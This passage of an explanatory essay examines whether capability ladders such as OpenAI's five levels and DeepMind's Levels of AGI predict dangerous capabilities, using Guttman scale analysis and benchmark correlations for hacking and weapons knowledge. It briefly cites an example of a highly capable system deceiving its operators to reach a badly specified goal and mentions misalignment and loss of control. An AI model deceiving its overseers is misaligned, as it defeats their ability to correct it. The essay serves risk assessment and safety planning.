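# Do levels of general AI capability predict dangerous capabilities?

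## Capability levels and dangerous capabilities

AI developers and researchers often describe progress in artificial intelligence using a capability ladder, an ordered list of levels of general ability. The best-known ladders lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Developers also watch for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as skilled hacking, help with biological weapons or automated AI research. If a system's level predicted its dangerous capabilities well, developers and governments could plan their safeguards around a single scale. Otherwise, they have to measure each dangerous capability separately.

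On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable their systems become relative to people, and that each laboratory show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure of progress, though it would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models do. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this one metric could inform safety standards shared between developers. Such limits guard against hacking or biological misuse only to the extent that those abilities rise with the general measure.

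### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented a five-level scale to its employees on 9 July 2024, and the news agency Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to the news site PYMNTS. The company meant to show the levels to investors and other outsiders as well, as Quartz reported at the time. The public knows them mainly through the press, which relied on a spokesperson's remarks and on an internal document that Bloomberg reproduced. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels from that document. In substance they are:

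1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organization.

Press accounts add detail on the middle levels. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a Reasoner as a system that does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. According to Quartz, an Agent acts on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI's leaders told staff in July 2024 that the company's systems were at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

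Each of these levels names a kind of work. The press accounts mention no test, success rate or number of tasks that a system must master to reach any of them, and the closest thing to a measurable quantity is "several days". Goldman also points out that AGI is missing from the list. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but the five levels don't make clear whether a system would meet that definition at Level 4, at Level 5 or somewhere beyond.

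The press accounts don't attach a risk to any level either. OpenAI did connect abilities of this kind with danger in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and that its systems were increasingly agentic, meaning able to act on their own over many steps. It expected such systems to soon be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm. Those descriptions resemble Innovators and Agents, although OpenAI did not name the levels in that passage.

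### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had posted a more exact scale in 2023. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly bounded set, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

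Performance runs from Level 0, which is software without AI, to Level 5. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions of the paper) at least the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", means better than all humans. The percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate speakers, not the whole population.

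A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some and worse on others. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they placed the models at Level 1. They don't specify what share of tasks should count as "most" in a test, but they expect a very high percentage, short of 100. They also note that the order in which a system gains particular skills may matter for safety, and that gaining strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be a bad combination. A single overall level hides that order, whereas a capability profile would show it by keeping separate scores for separate abilities.

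Google's levels, proposed by Morris and colleagues, include a separate scale for autonomy, so Axios was mistaken in writing that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google's refer to AI that acts autonomously. The scale runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent, which is fully autonomous. Progress in capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, meaning that people could then successfully deploy and adopt AI in that role, but a designer may still give a very capable system a less autonomous role. The table combines the capability and autonomy scales for general systems.

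| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system at this level | Autonomy likely unlocked by a general system | Example risks of that autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Consultant | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Collaborator | Attachment to AI personalities, rapid social change |
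| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | Expert | Mass loss of jobs |
| 4 Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | Agent | Misalignment, concentration of power |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Agent | Misalignment, concentration of power |

### What the DeepMind ladder predicts about risk

Unlike the reported OpenAI levels, those of Morris and colleagues come with predictions about risk. Below Expert, they expect risks to come more from accidental or malicious use of AI than from the systems themselves. At Expert, they expect AI to disrupt the economy and displace workers, while some earlier risks, such as a system getting a task wrong, should ease. They think many of the concerns about extreme risk, including risk to human survival, are most likely to emerge at Exceptional and Superhuman.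 Their example is a system that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. They also place full autonomy at these two levels, and with it the risk of misalignment, in which a system pursues ends its makers did not intend.

These predictions may rule out less than they appear to. Risks below Expert could come mostly from human misuse and still be large. A Competent system that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would be consistent with the prediction. Morris and colleagues use loss of control as their example of extreme risk at the top of the ladder, so the ladder offers least guidance on hacking and biological weapons, where the worry is largely about people using AI as a tool. "Full autonomy" also sets a high bar. It implies a system that behaves as its users intend without continuous oversight and consults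 them when it should, so an agent that works alone for a day and does something reckless might not qualify. Morris and colleagues also allow that uneven abilities may make higher autonomy possible early for the particular tasks at which a system is strong.

Morris and colleagues rely on judgement to link their levels to particular risks, and they call a more complete analysis of the risks at each level a critical step still to be taken. They also propose no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for assigning a level. At about the same time, Anthropic, another AI developer, published a safety policy that ties levels of risk to specific dangerous capabilities. Morris and colleagues suggest that a future AGI benchmark could include items matched to those capabilities, which would connect their levels to particular risks.

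### Dangerous capabilities and danger thresholds

In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that more capable systems create larger risks because the same growth in computing power, data and better methods that improves useful skills may also produce harmful ones. For example, a system that writes better code might write code to copy itself. This argument makes it plausible that dangerous capabilities generally increase with general capability, but it doesn't establish when, or at what level of general capability, they will appear. Grey and Segerie illustrate the argument with rising curves, which they say are not a forecast.

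OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable harm on about that scale. It differs from a propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A danger threshold is a level of one dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI sets two for each capability it tracks, called High and Critical, and its safety policy covers the safeguards they trigger. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising that policy in August 2026, so the thresholds below are those of April 2025.

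In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. The threshold depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it, so testing the model alone can only estimate uplift.

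One way for a model to reach the Critical level in hacking is to find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-defended real-world systems, given suitable tools but no human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says Astra is the first model the company has placed at this level.

In AI research, a model reaches the High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold is defined by an organisation's output, which depends on how the researchers use the model as well as on the model itself.

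None of these thresholds includes a level of general ability. They also differ in kind, so a scale of general ability that tracked one closely might track the others badly.

### The order, timing and screening claims

A ladder could be informative about danger in several ways, and evidence for one of them need not support the rest.

The order claim holds that abilities, including dangerous ones, arrive in the order of the levels. For OpenAI's levels, this implies that AI acts reliably for several days before it contributes to invention. For DeepMind's, it implies that full autonomy and most extreme risks come after general systems have passed Competent and Expert. An Innovator that is not yet an Agent would count against the claim, as would a fully autonomous system that is only Competent at most tasks. One surprisingly good result on one task would not be enough to refute the DeepMind version,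 because Morris and colleagues' "most tasks" rule allows a system to do unusually well on some tasks. But if dangerous capabilities regularly appeared among those exceptions, the order of the levels would predict them poorly. Whether the levels have to come in order at all is a question about how people defined them, and it should be settled before looking at any data.

The timing claim is stronger. It holds that the date a rung is reached can be used to predict, within a useful margin, when a dangerous capability will arrive. Let *t*(R) be the date on which some system first reaches rung R, and *t*(D) the date on which some system first crosses danger threshold D. The order claim is only about which date comes first, while the timing claim requires that somebody can predict the gap, *t*(D) − *t*(R), beforehand. A margin is reasonably called useful if the error is small compared with the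 time a developer needs to prepare safeguards. A forecast that is off by two years is of little help if the safeguards take six months. Widely varying gaps would count against the claim, as would a dangerous capability that jumped while the general level stayed the same. A single pair of dates proves little either way, since anyone can find a rung that preceded a given danger in hindsight.

According to the screening claim, a system below a given level of general capability can be assumed to lack a given dangerous capability. This claim has the most direct practical use, because a developer or regulator who accepted it could skip the dangerous-capability tests for every system below that level. It is also the easiest to refute, because one system below the level and above the danger threshold is enough, even if that system is not a general one. AlphaFold is Superhuman at its single task but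 does not rank as a general AI, so a specialised biology model could in principle refute the claim without changing the order in which general models advance.

Failures to find such a system deserve more caution than successes. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort, tools and computing power that testers use to draw out a model's full ability, so a poor result may reflect too little elicitation. The comparison also depends on how levels are assigned. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous capabilities in an AGI benchmark, since most such skills also have good uses. That may be sensible for describing a system, but a level based partly on a hacking test cannot then serve as independent evidence about hacking. To test any of the three claims fairly, researchers have to set a system's level using other tasks before they look at the dangerous ones.

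## Whether the levels come in a fixed order

Google DeepMind's performance levels come in order by definition. An Expert system matches the top 10% of skilled adults on most tasks, so it also meets the standard for Competent, which is matching the top half. OpenAI's definition of "Agent" doesn't require a system to be a "Reasoner", so the order of its levels is a claim about how AI develops, and it could be false.

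The guarantee from Morris and colleagues at DeepMind covers only overall performance. It does not cover dangerous capabilities such as hacking, or autonomy, which they describe only as correlated with the levels. The claim that the levels come in a fixed order therefore needs evidence for both dangerous capabilities and autonomy.

### Manheim's objection

In 2024, in response to the press reports, the policy researcher David Manheim argued that OpenAI's levels are not really levels. The argument runs as follows:

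1. The five descriptions name distinct applications or outcomes of AI, not degrees of one thing.
2. Calling them levels implies that OpenAI knows what each one requires and has a roadmap on which they arrive in sequence. Manheim found both hard to believe.
3. Among people, these abilities don't require one another. Some people work independently but could not solve problems at doctoral level, and many organizations without a single PhD run grocery stores, taxi companies or factories.
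4. Developers were already building AI agents to work for days without supervision. The agents failed partly because the underlying models were too weak and partly because the software around them was immature, so it was unclear whether AI would innovate before or after it could work alone.

Manheim concluded that nobody knew what OpenAI's next major model would be. It might be an Agent without doctoral-level reasoning, an Innovator that could not work alone for days, or even an Organization that could not innovate. Manheim suspected that the levels were mainly marketing that made the company's progress look predictable.

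The first premise holds up well. The reported descriptions mix the quality of reasoning, the length of unsupervised work, the novelty of the results and the scale of the enterprise, and a system can improve on one of these without improving on the others. Manheim also compared the levels with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. A Reasoner might surpass people in speed, an Innovator in quality of thought, and an Organization by combining many smaller intelligences. On that reading, a system gains a different kind of ability at each level.

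The comparison with people proves less. A shopkeeper who never went to university still remembers yesterday's orders, notices a missing delivery and recovers from mistakes. OpenAI's ladder lists none of these abilities, though an AI agent may need all of them. This example shows that independent work doesn't logically require doctoral-level reasoning, but language models learn very differently from people and might still acquire the two in OpenAI's order. Manheim's argument shows that the order claim needs evidence, but doesn't refute it.

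### Prerequisites and common causes

A defender of the ladder can accept that the levels are different things and still expect them in roughly this order, possibly because lower levels are rough prerequisites for higher ones. An agent has to solve many small problems to reach its goal. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%. Good problem-solving would then have to come before long independent work. The calculation is crude, since a real agent can notice an error and fix it.

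The levels might also share a common cause. Larger training runs and better methods may improve many abilities together, and correlations between benchmark scores can help test this. If some abilities need more training than others, they will appear later even if no ability is a component of another.

A developer cannot skip a level that is a true prerequisite for later ones. But if the levels come in order only because they share a common cause, a developer can break the order by training a model specifically for one ability, as makers of specialised biology tools do. The screening claim is therefore much more reliable if the levels are prerequisites.

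Some of the best evidence for a stable order comes from small models learning simple tasks. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers tested successive saved versions of each model on 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

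Liu and colleagues recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task, then compared the order of the tasks between models. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, with a low of 0.64, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Copying came first, simple text operations followed, and multistep arithmetic came towards the end. The chained tasks mostly came after their component tasks.

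This supports the idea of prerequisites, but the researchers built the chained tasks out of the simple ones, and OpenAI's "Innovator" level isn't built out of its "Agent" level in that way. The order was also consistent only when Liu and colleagues used the same accuracy threshold for every model, not when they set each model's threshold as a fraction of its own best score. So even for very simple skills, the order depends partly on how researchers set the threshold, and the press accounts of OpenAI's levels don't mention one.

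The study offers less support for the timing claim, because the amount of training before a skill appeared varied between models even where the order was similar. Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of chained tasks that they had left out of the analysis, and the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But they based these predictions on the same model's scores on other tasks at the same points in training, so the method can estimate missing scores but doesn't forecast future ones.

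Larger general-purpose systems are uneven too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their capabilities "jagged", meaning that they vary widely among tasks and contexts. It reports large improvements in mathematics, coding and scientific research, but also that simple errors could still derail a project with many steps. This unevenness fits the order of OpenAI's levels, in which reasoning comes before independent work. Unevenness is evidence against the order only when a system does better at a higher level than at a lower one.

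The reply to Manheim therefore supports a weak version of the order claim, that the levels tend to arrive in sequence. It is much less useful for predicting dangerous capabilities, because their prerequisites may appear at any level. Breaking into a well-defended network probably takes some of the persistence of an Agent, but explaining a known laboratory method to a novice may take little more than knowledge and clear writing, which a Chatbot could have.

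### Testing for a cumulative scale

Researchers can check a proposed order by testing whether the data form a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale, on which passing one level implies passing every lower level. Five levels allow 32 different patterns of passes and failures, but a perfect scale allows only six of them, from no passes to five. On a perfect scale, knowing how many levels a system has passed is enough to know which ones, and for any two systems, one has passed every level that the other has.

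The table shows five invented systems on OpenAI's ladder, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| System | Chatbot | Reasoner | Agent | Innovator | Organization | Pattern expected from the number of passes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10000 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11000 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11000 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11100 | 2 |
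| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11110 | 0 |

System C is an Agent but not a Reasoner, and System D is an Innovator but not an Agent. Manheim thought both combinations possible. System C passed two rungs, so a perfect scale predicts the pattern 11000, and the actual pattern differs from it in two cells. System D also differs from its expected pattern in two cells. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of cells without an error:

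reproducibility = 1 − 4/25 = 0.84

The usual minimum is 0.90, so the ladder fails this test.

Even 0.84 is flattering, because some of the cells are easy to predict. All five systems pass the Chatbot rung and none passes the Organization rung. Someone who ignored the ladder and guessed the commonest result on each rung would be right 5, 3, 3, 3 and 5 times, which makes 19 cells out of 25, or 0.76. The coefficient of scalability measures how much of the remaining gap the ladder closes:

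scalability = (0.84 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.33

The usual minimum for scalability is 0.60. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, from California State University, Northridge, applies the same formula to ten people answering five questions. Reproducibility is 0.90 and guessing gives 0.60, so scalability is 0.75. Scalability is more useful than reproducibility for a ladder with a very easy or very hard rung. Removing the Chatbot and Organization rungs from the invented example would lower reproducibility to 0.73 but leave scalability at 0.33.

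Some software passes both tests. In *The Use of Electronic Data Capture Tools in Clinical Trials* (2009), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues surveyed 259 Canadian trials and developed a six-level scale for the sophistication of their data systems. Its reproducibility was 0.901 and its scalability was 0.79. They expected the scale to be cumulative because a system with advanced features would, by definition, also have the basic ones. The result shows that a software scale can be cumulative, but it gives little reason to expect that OpenAI's is, because developers of general AI don't add abilities one by one in this way.

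The verdict also depends on how researchers count errors. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, notes that the definition of an error is ambiguous and that Louis Guttman, after whom the scale is named, arranged the data to minimise errors. In the invented example, Systems C and D would each fit the ladder perfectly if one cell changed. Counting one error for each system raises reproducibility to 0.92 and scalability to 0.67, so the ladder passes. Swapping the Agent and Innovator rungs has the same effect, even with the stricter count, because System D then fits perfectly. A researcher looking for any scale at all could reasonably make that swap, but someone testing OpenAI's ladder could not, because the order of the rungs is what they are testing.

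Linacre doubts that the coefficients say much about data quality, and prefers the Rasch model, a probabilistic version of the scale. In that model, the chance of passing an item depends on the gap between ability *a* and difficulty *d*:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

A strong system may therefore occasionally fail an easy item even if the order holds. Linacre simulated data that fit this model and found that reproducibility depended on how widely abilities varied, and that a reproducibility of 0.9 implied a wide range. A mixture of very weak and very strong AI models would therefore reach 0.9 more easily than a group of leading models with similar abilities, even if the same order held for both.

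The example also shows how the order claim can hold while the screening claim fails. If developers released the five systems in alphabetical order, System A would be the first Chatbot, B the first Reasoner, C the first Agent and D the first Innovator, which is the predicted order. But a regulator who exempted every system below Reasoner from tests of autonomous hacking would exempt System C, even though it is already an Agent. Researchers cannot detect this problem from the dates on which some system first reached each level, so they have to check which levels each system has reached.

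Psychologists face the same difficulty with children. In *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills*, tasks formed a sequence for the group as a whole, and the researchers used a Guttman analysis to test whether individual children passed them in that order. They also merged tasks of similar difficulty into pairs and gave a child credit for a pair if the child passed either task. Merging Agent and Innovator this way would raise the invented ladder's reproducibility from 0.84 to 0.90 without any change in the systems.

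### How merging rules decide the level

Any overall level combines many abilities, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the abilities themselves. On DeepMind's scale, a hypothetical system with ten abilities might be Emerging (Level 1) at ethical reasoning, Competent (Level 2) at three others, Expert (Level 3) at five, and Exceptional (Level 4) at chemical engineering. Its overall level could be any of these four, depending on the rule.

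| Rule: the system must reach the level in… | Overall level | What this implies about any single ability |
|---|---|---|
| every ability | 1 Emerging | It is at this level or higher |
| at least 90% of abilities | 2 Competent | Nothing certain |
| more than half of abilities | 3 Expert | Nothing certain |
| at least one ability | 4 Exceptional | It is at this level or lower |

The "most tasks" rule of Morris and colleagues falls somewhere in the middle two rows. The higher the required share, the more tasks a system can do well without its overall level reflecting it. If the share were 90%, a system could be Expert at 89 tasks out of 100 and still rank as Emerging because of the other 11.

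Morris and colleagues' warning about chemical engineering and ethical reasoning applies to the invented system, whose chemical skill is three levels above its ethical reasoning. A rating of Competent or Expert would not reveal the level of either skill. They recommend that developers describe the mixture of levels in a model's documentation, which would show the gap.

A minimum over all abilities hides peaks even more. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a ladder of autonomy with a threshold for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or tool use. Let *F*(*s*, *f*) be the score of system *s* in family *f*, and *θ*(*f*, *L*) the threshold for that family at level *L*. The system reaches the level only if

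*F*(*s*, *f*) ≥ *θ*(*f*, *L*) for every family *f*.

Each family score is itself a minimum, the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, so a single poor result can hold down the level of a system that excels at everything else. Chojecki treats the list of family scores as the main result and a single combined score as optional, so a system's strengths are hidden only if people quote the level alone.

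The minimum rule is useful for showing that a system is good enough at everything. The screening claim instead depends on an upper limit on what the system can do, and of the rules in the table, only the one based on the strongest ability provides that. But to use this rule, testers must also measure the dangerous abilities, so screening saves them no work.

A finer measure of breadth would not solve this. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised Morris and colleagues for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality based on the range of tasks a system masters. A system's level on this scale doesn't show whether hacking is one of those tasks.

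Whole definitions of AGI disagree in the same way. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The audit applied five kinds of definition, as well as the view that AGI has no single shared definition, to evidence from 2024 and 2025:

- Definitions based on task performance could support the claim, if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough.
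- Definitions based on replacing workers gave no clear answer without evidence about the labour market.
- DeepMind's levels placed the systems at Emerging.
- Definitions based on a psychological profile of human abilities did not support the claim, because the systems had serious weaknesses such as poor long-term memory storage.
- Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it either. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

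Those systems are now out of date, but the disagreement came from the definitions. The disagreement matters for the timing claim because the date on which AI "reaches" a level may depend on the definition as well as on the systems. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring without an independent check, which is a clear weakness of the audit.

Aguilera Briones judged the definitions by how well they could settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. DeepMind's levels did well on breadth and on stating the role of autonomy, but only partly met the standard for a usable test. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition for triggering safeguards should instead prompt action early, and could reasonably allow false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public verdict. A developer might therefore want one merging rule for announcing progress and another for deciding when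 to test for danger.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework that gives a capability profile instead of a single level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

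The framework has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent third party audits the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers estimate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty, and how uncertain that estimate is. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems. They also report large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

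A profile removes the need to assume an order. Systems B and C in the earlier example have both passed two rungs, but a profile would show that they are good at different things. Researchers could also use profiles to study whether one ability requires another, for example by checking whether any system that plans poorly can carry out a long cyberattack.

Each faculty still groups some distinct abilities together. Burnell and colleagues place knowledge of coding, medicine, law and history under memory, and say the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of its tasks. A system with exceptional knowledge of chemistry and poor knowledge of law could then get an ordinary score for memory. Hacking has no faculty of its own and draws on several, including knowledge of code, planning and the ability to control a computer.

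Burnell and colleagues also propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas DeepMind's earlier levels used adults who have the relevant skill. Very few people in a representative sample would be virologists or professional hackers, so even the 99th percentile might fall well short of expert skill in those fields.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends partly on the software around it. This supports Manheim's point about agents, since better software around the same model could raise the system's level.

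Burnell and colleagues keep propensities, such as willingness to take risks and alignment with human values, separate from the ten faculties. Two systems with the same profile could therefore behave very differently if someone asked for help with a weapon. The distinction also complicates the warning about ethical reasoning, because a system might reason well about ethics when tested and still give dangerous help. A high score for ethical reasoning would not be enough to offset strong chemical skills.

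Burnell and colleagues think that a system unable to plan would probably struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such links between the faculties and practical work. They consider it essential to test a system in the setting where people will use it, whatever its profile.

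## Correlations across models

A capability profile, such as the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues, is worth the extra work only if abilities vary separately across models. If all abilities rose and fell together, a single number would give the same information, and a test of general ability would also measure dangerous capabilities. Researchers can check whether abilities vary together by giving many models the same tests and comparing the scores.

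The results are mainly relevant to the screening claim, which depends on how dangerous a generally weak model can be. They are less relevant to the timing claim, since most of these studies compare models without recording when each ability appeared. They are barely relevant to the order claim, because a general score is a continuous scale with no distinct levels.

### Building a general capability score

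A general capability score is one number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built one to find out whether common AI safety tests were really measuring general ability under another name. They worked in four steps:

1. They drew up a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The main table had 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, which covered everyday reasoning, mathematics, medical exam questions and general knowledge.
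2. They standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. On a benchmark with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a score of 75% becomes +1. Easy and hard benchmarks then count equally.
3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most.
4. They used each model's weighted sum as its general capability score.

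If *z* stands for a standardised result and *w* for a weight, the score of model *i* is

score(*i*) = *w*₁*z*(*i*,1) + *w*₂*z*(*i*,2) + … + *w*₁₂*z*(*i*,12)

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. With 12 equal weights, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The examples that Ren and colleagues list run from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model of the time, to −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen 1.5.

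The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, meaning the differences among the 26 models across all 12 benchmarks. That sounds like the discovery of a single underlying ability, but it is close to a restatement of how well the benchmarks correlate with one another. If *K* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between their benchmarks. With *K* = 12, the formula gives 0.70. The component therefore summarises the overlap between the benchmarks but does not explain it.

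The last step is to compare the general score with a test of something else. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for general ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for danger. The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Danger scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 would correlate perfectly with general scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, even though the last model is far more dangerous than the rest. A high rank correlation can therefore occur alongside a sudden jump in danger, which is the main possibility to rule out before accepting the timing claim.

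### Hazardous knowledge

For dangerous capabilities, Ren and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The correlations with the general score were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 87.5% means 0.875.)

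The WMDP correlations are negative because the researchers scored every test as a safety test, with a higher number meaning a safer model. A model therefore lost points on WMDP for each hazardous question it answered correctly. With the sign reversed, the correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge was strongly positive, at 0.81 to 0.88.

These correlations are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. But the general score correlated about as strongly with ordinary academic tests, at 0.777 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.888 with QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Models that did well on exams in general also did well on WMDP.

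Even a correlation this strong allows exceptions, and screening models by general capability would miss them. If both scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.86 would place about 17% of the models with below-average general scores above average for hazardous knowledge. A regulator could miss fewer of these models by lowering the general score below which models are excused from testing, but would then excuse fewer models.

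Ren and colleagues concluded that the potential for weaponisation rises significantly as models become more capable. Their data support a narrower claim about models' knowledge. A model that can identify the difficult step in a procedure may still be unable to guide someone through it, and only trials with people can measure how much uplift it provides.

Researchers can directly compare what models know about hacking with how well they do it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for 18 models on four tests of cybersecurity knowledge and on CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The table shows some of the scores on one knowledge test, CyberMetric, and the number of CyBench exercises solved.

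| Model | Correct answers on CyberMetric | CyBench exercises solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.3% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning off | 87.1% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning on | 86.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% | 10 |

Three models answered more than 80% of the knowledge questions correctly but solved none of the exercises. Three others had identical knowledge scores, yet one of them solved eight times as many exercises as the others. When Qwen 3 8B was allowed to reason at length before acting, it solved two exercises instead of none, while its knowledge score fell slightly. The strongest models led on both tests, so knowledge has some relevance. But once most models know the material, a knowledge test can no longer be used to tell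 which of them can apply it.

Shanghai AI Lab also plotted success at hacking against an overall capability score. Models below 0.4 on that score posed almost no measurable risk, and risk rose clearly above 0.8. Two weaknesses in the score limit how strongly this result supports screening. First, half of the score's weight comes from the four cybersecurity knowledge tests, so it partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Second, the lab scaled each benchmark so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1. Adding one much stronger model would lower the other models' scores, so 0.4 doesn't mark a fixed level of ability. The lab also ran each exercise only once, with a cap of 30 messages, so some of the zero success rates may understate what the models can do.

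### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The models and benchmarks in the 2024 study are now several generations old. Once leading models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers replace it with a harder one. Few models have scores on both the old benchmarks and the new ones, so a table of scores by model and benchmark is mostly empty.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way round this. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind. Their method estimates the ability *C* of each model *m* and the difficulty *D* of each benchmark *b* together, on one scale:

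score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*b*)(*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*))))

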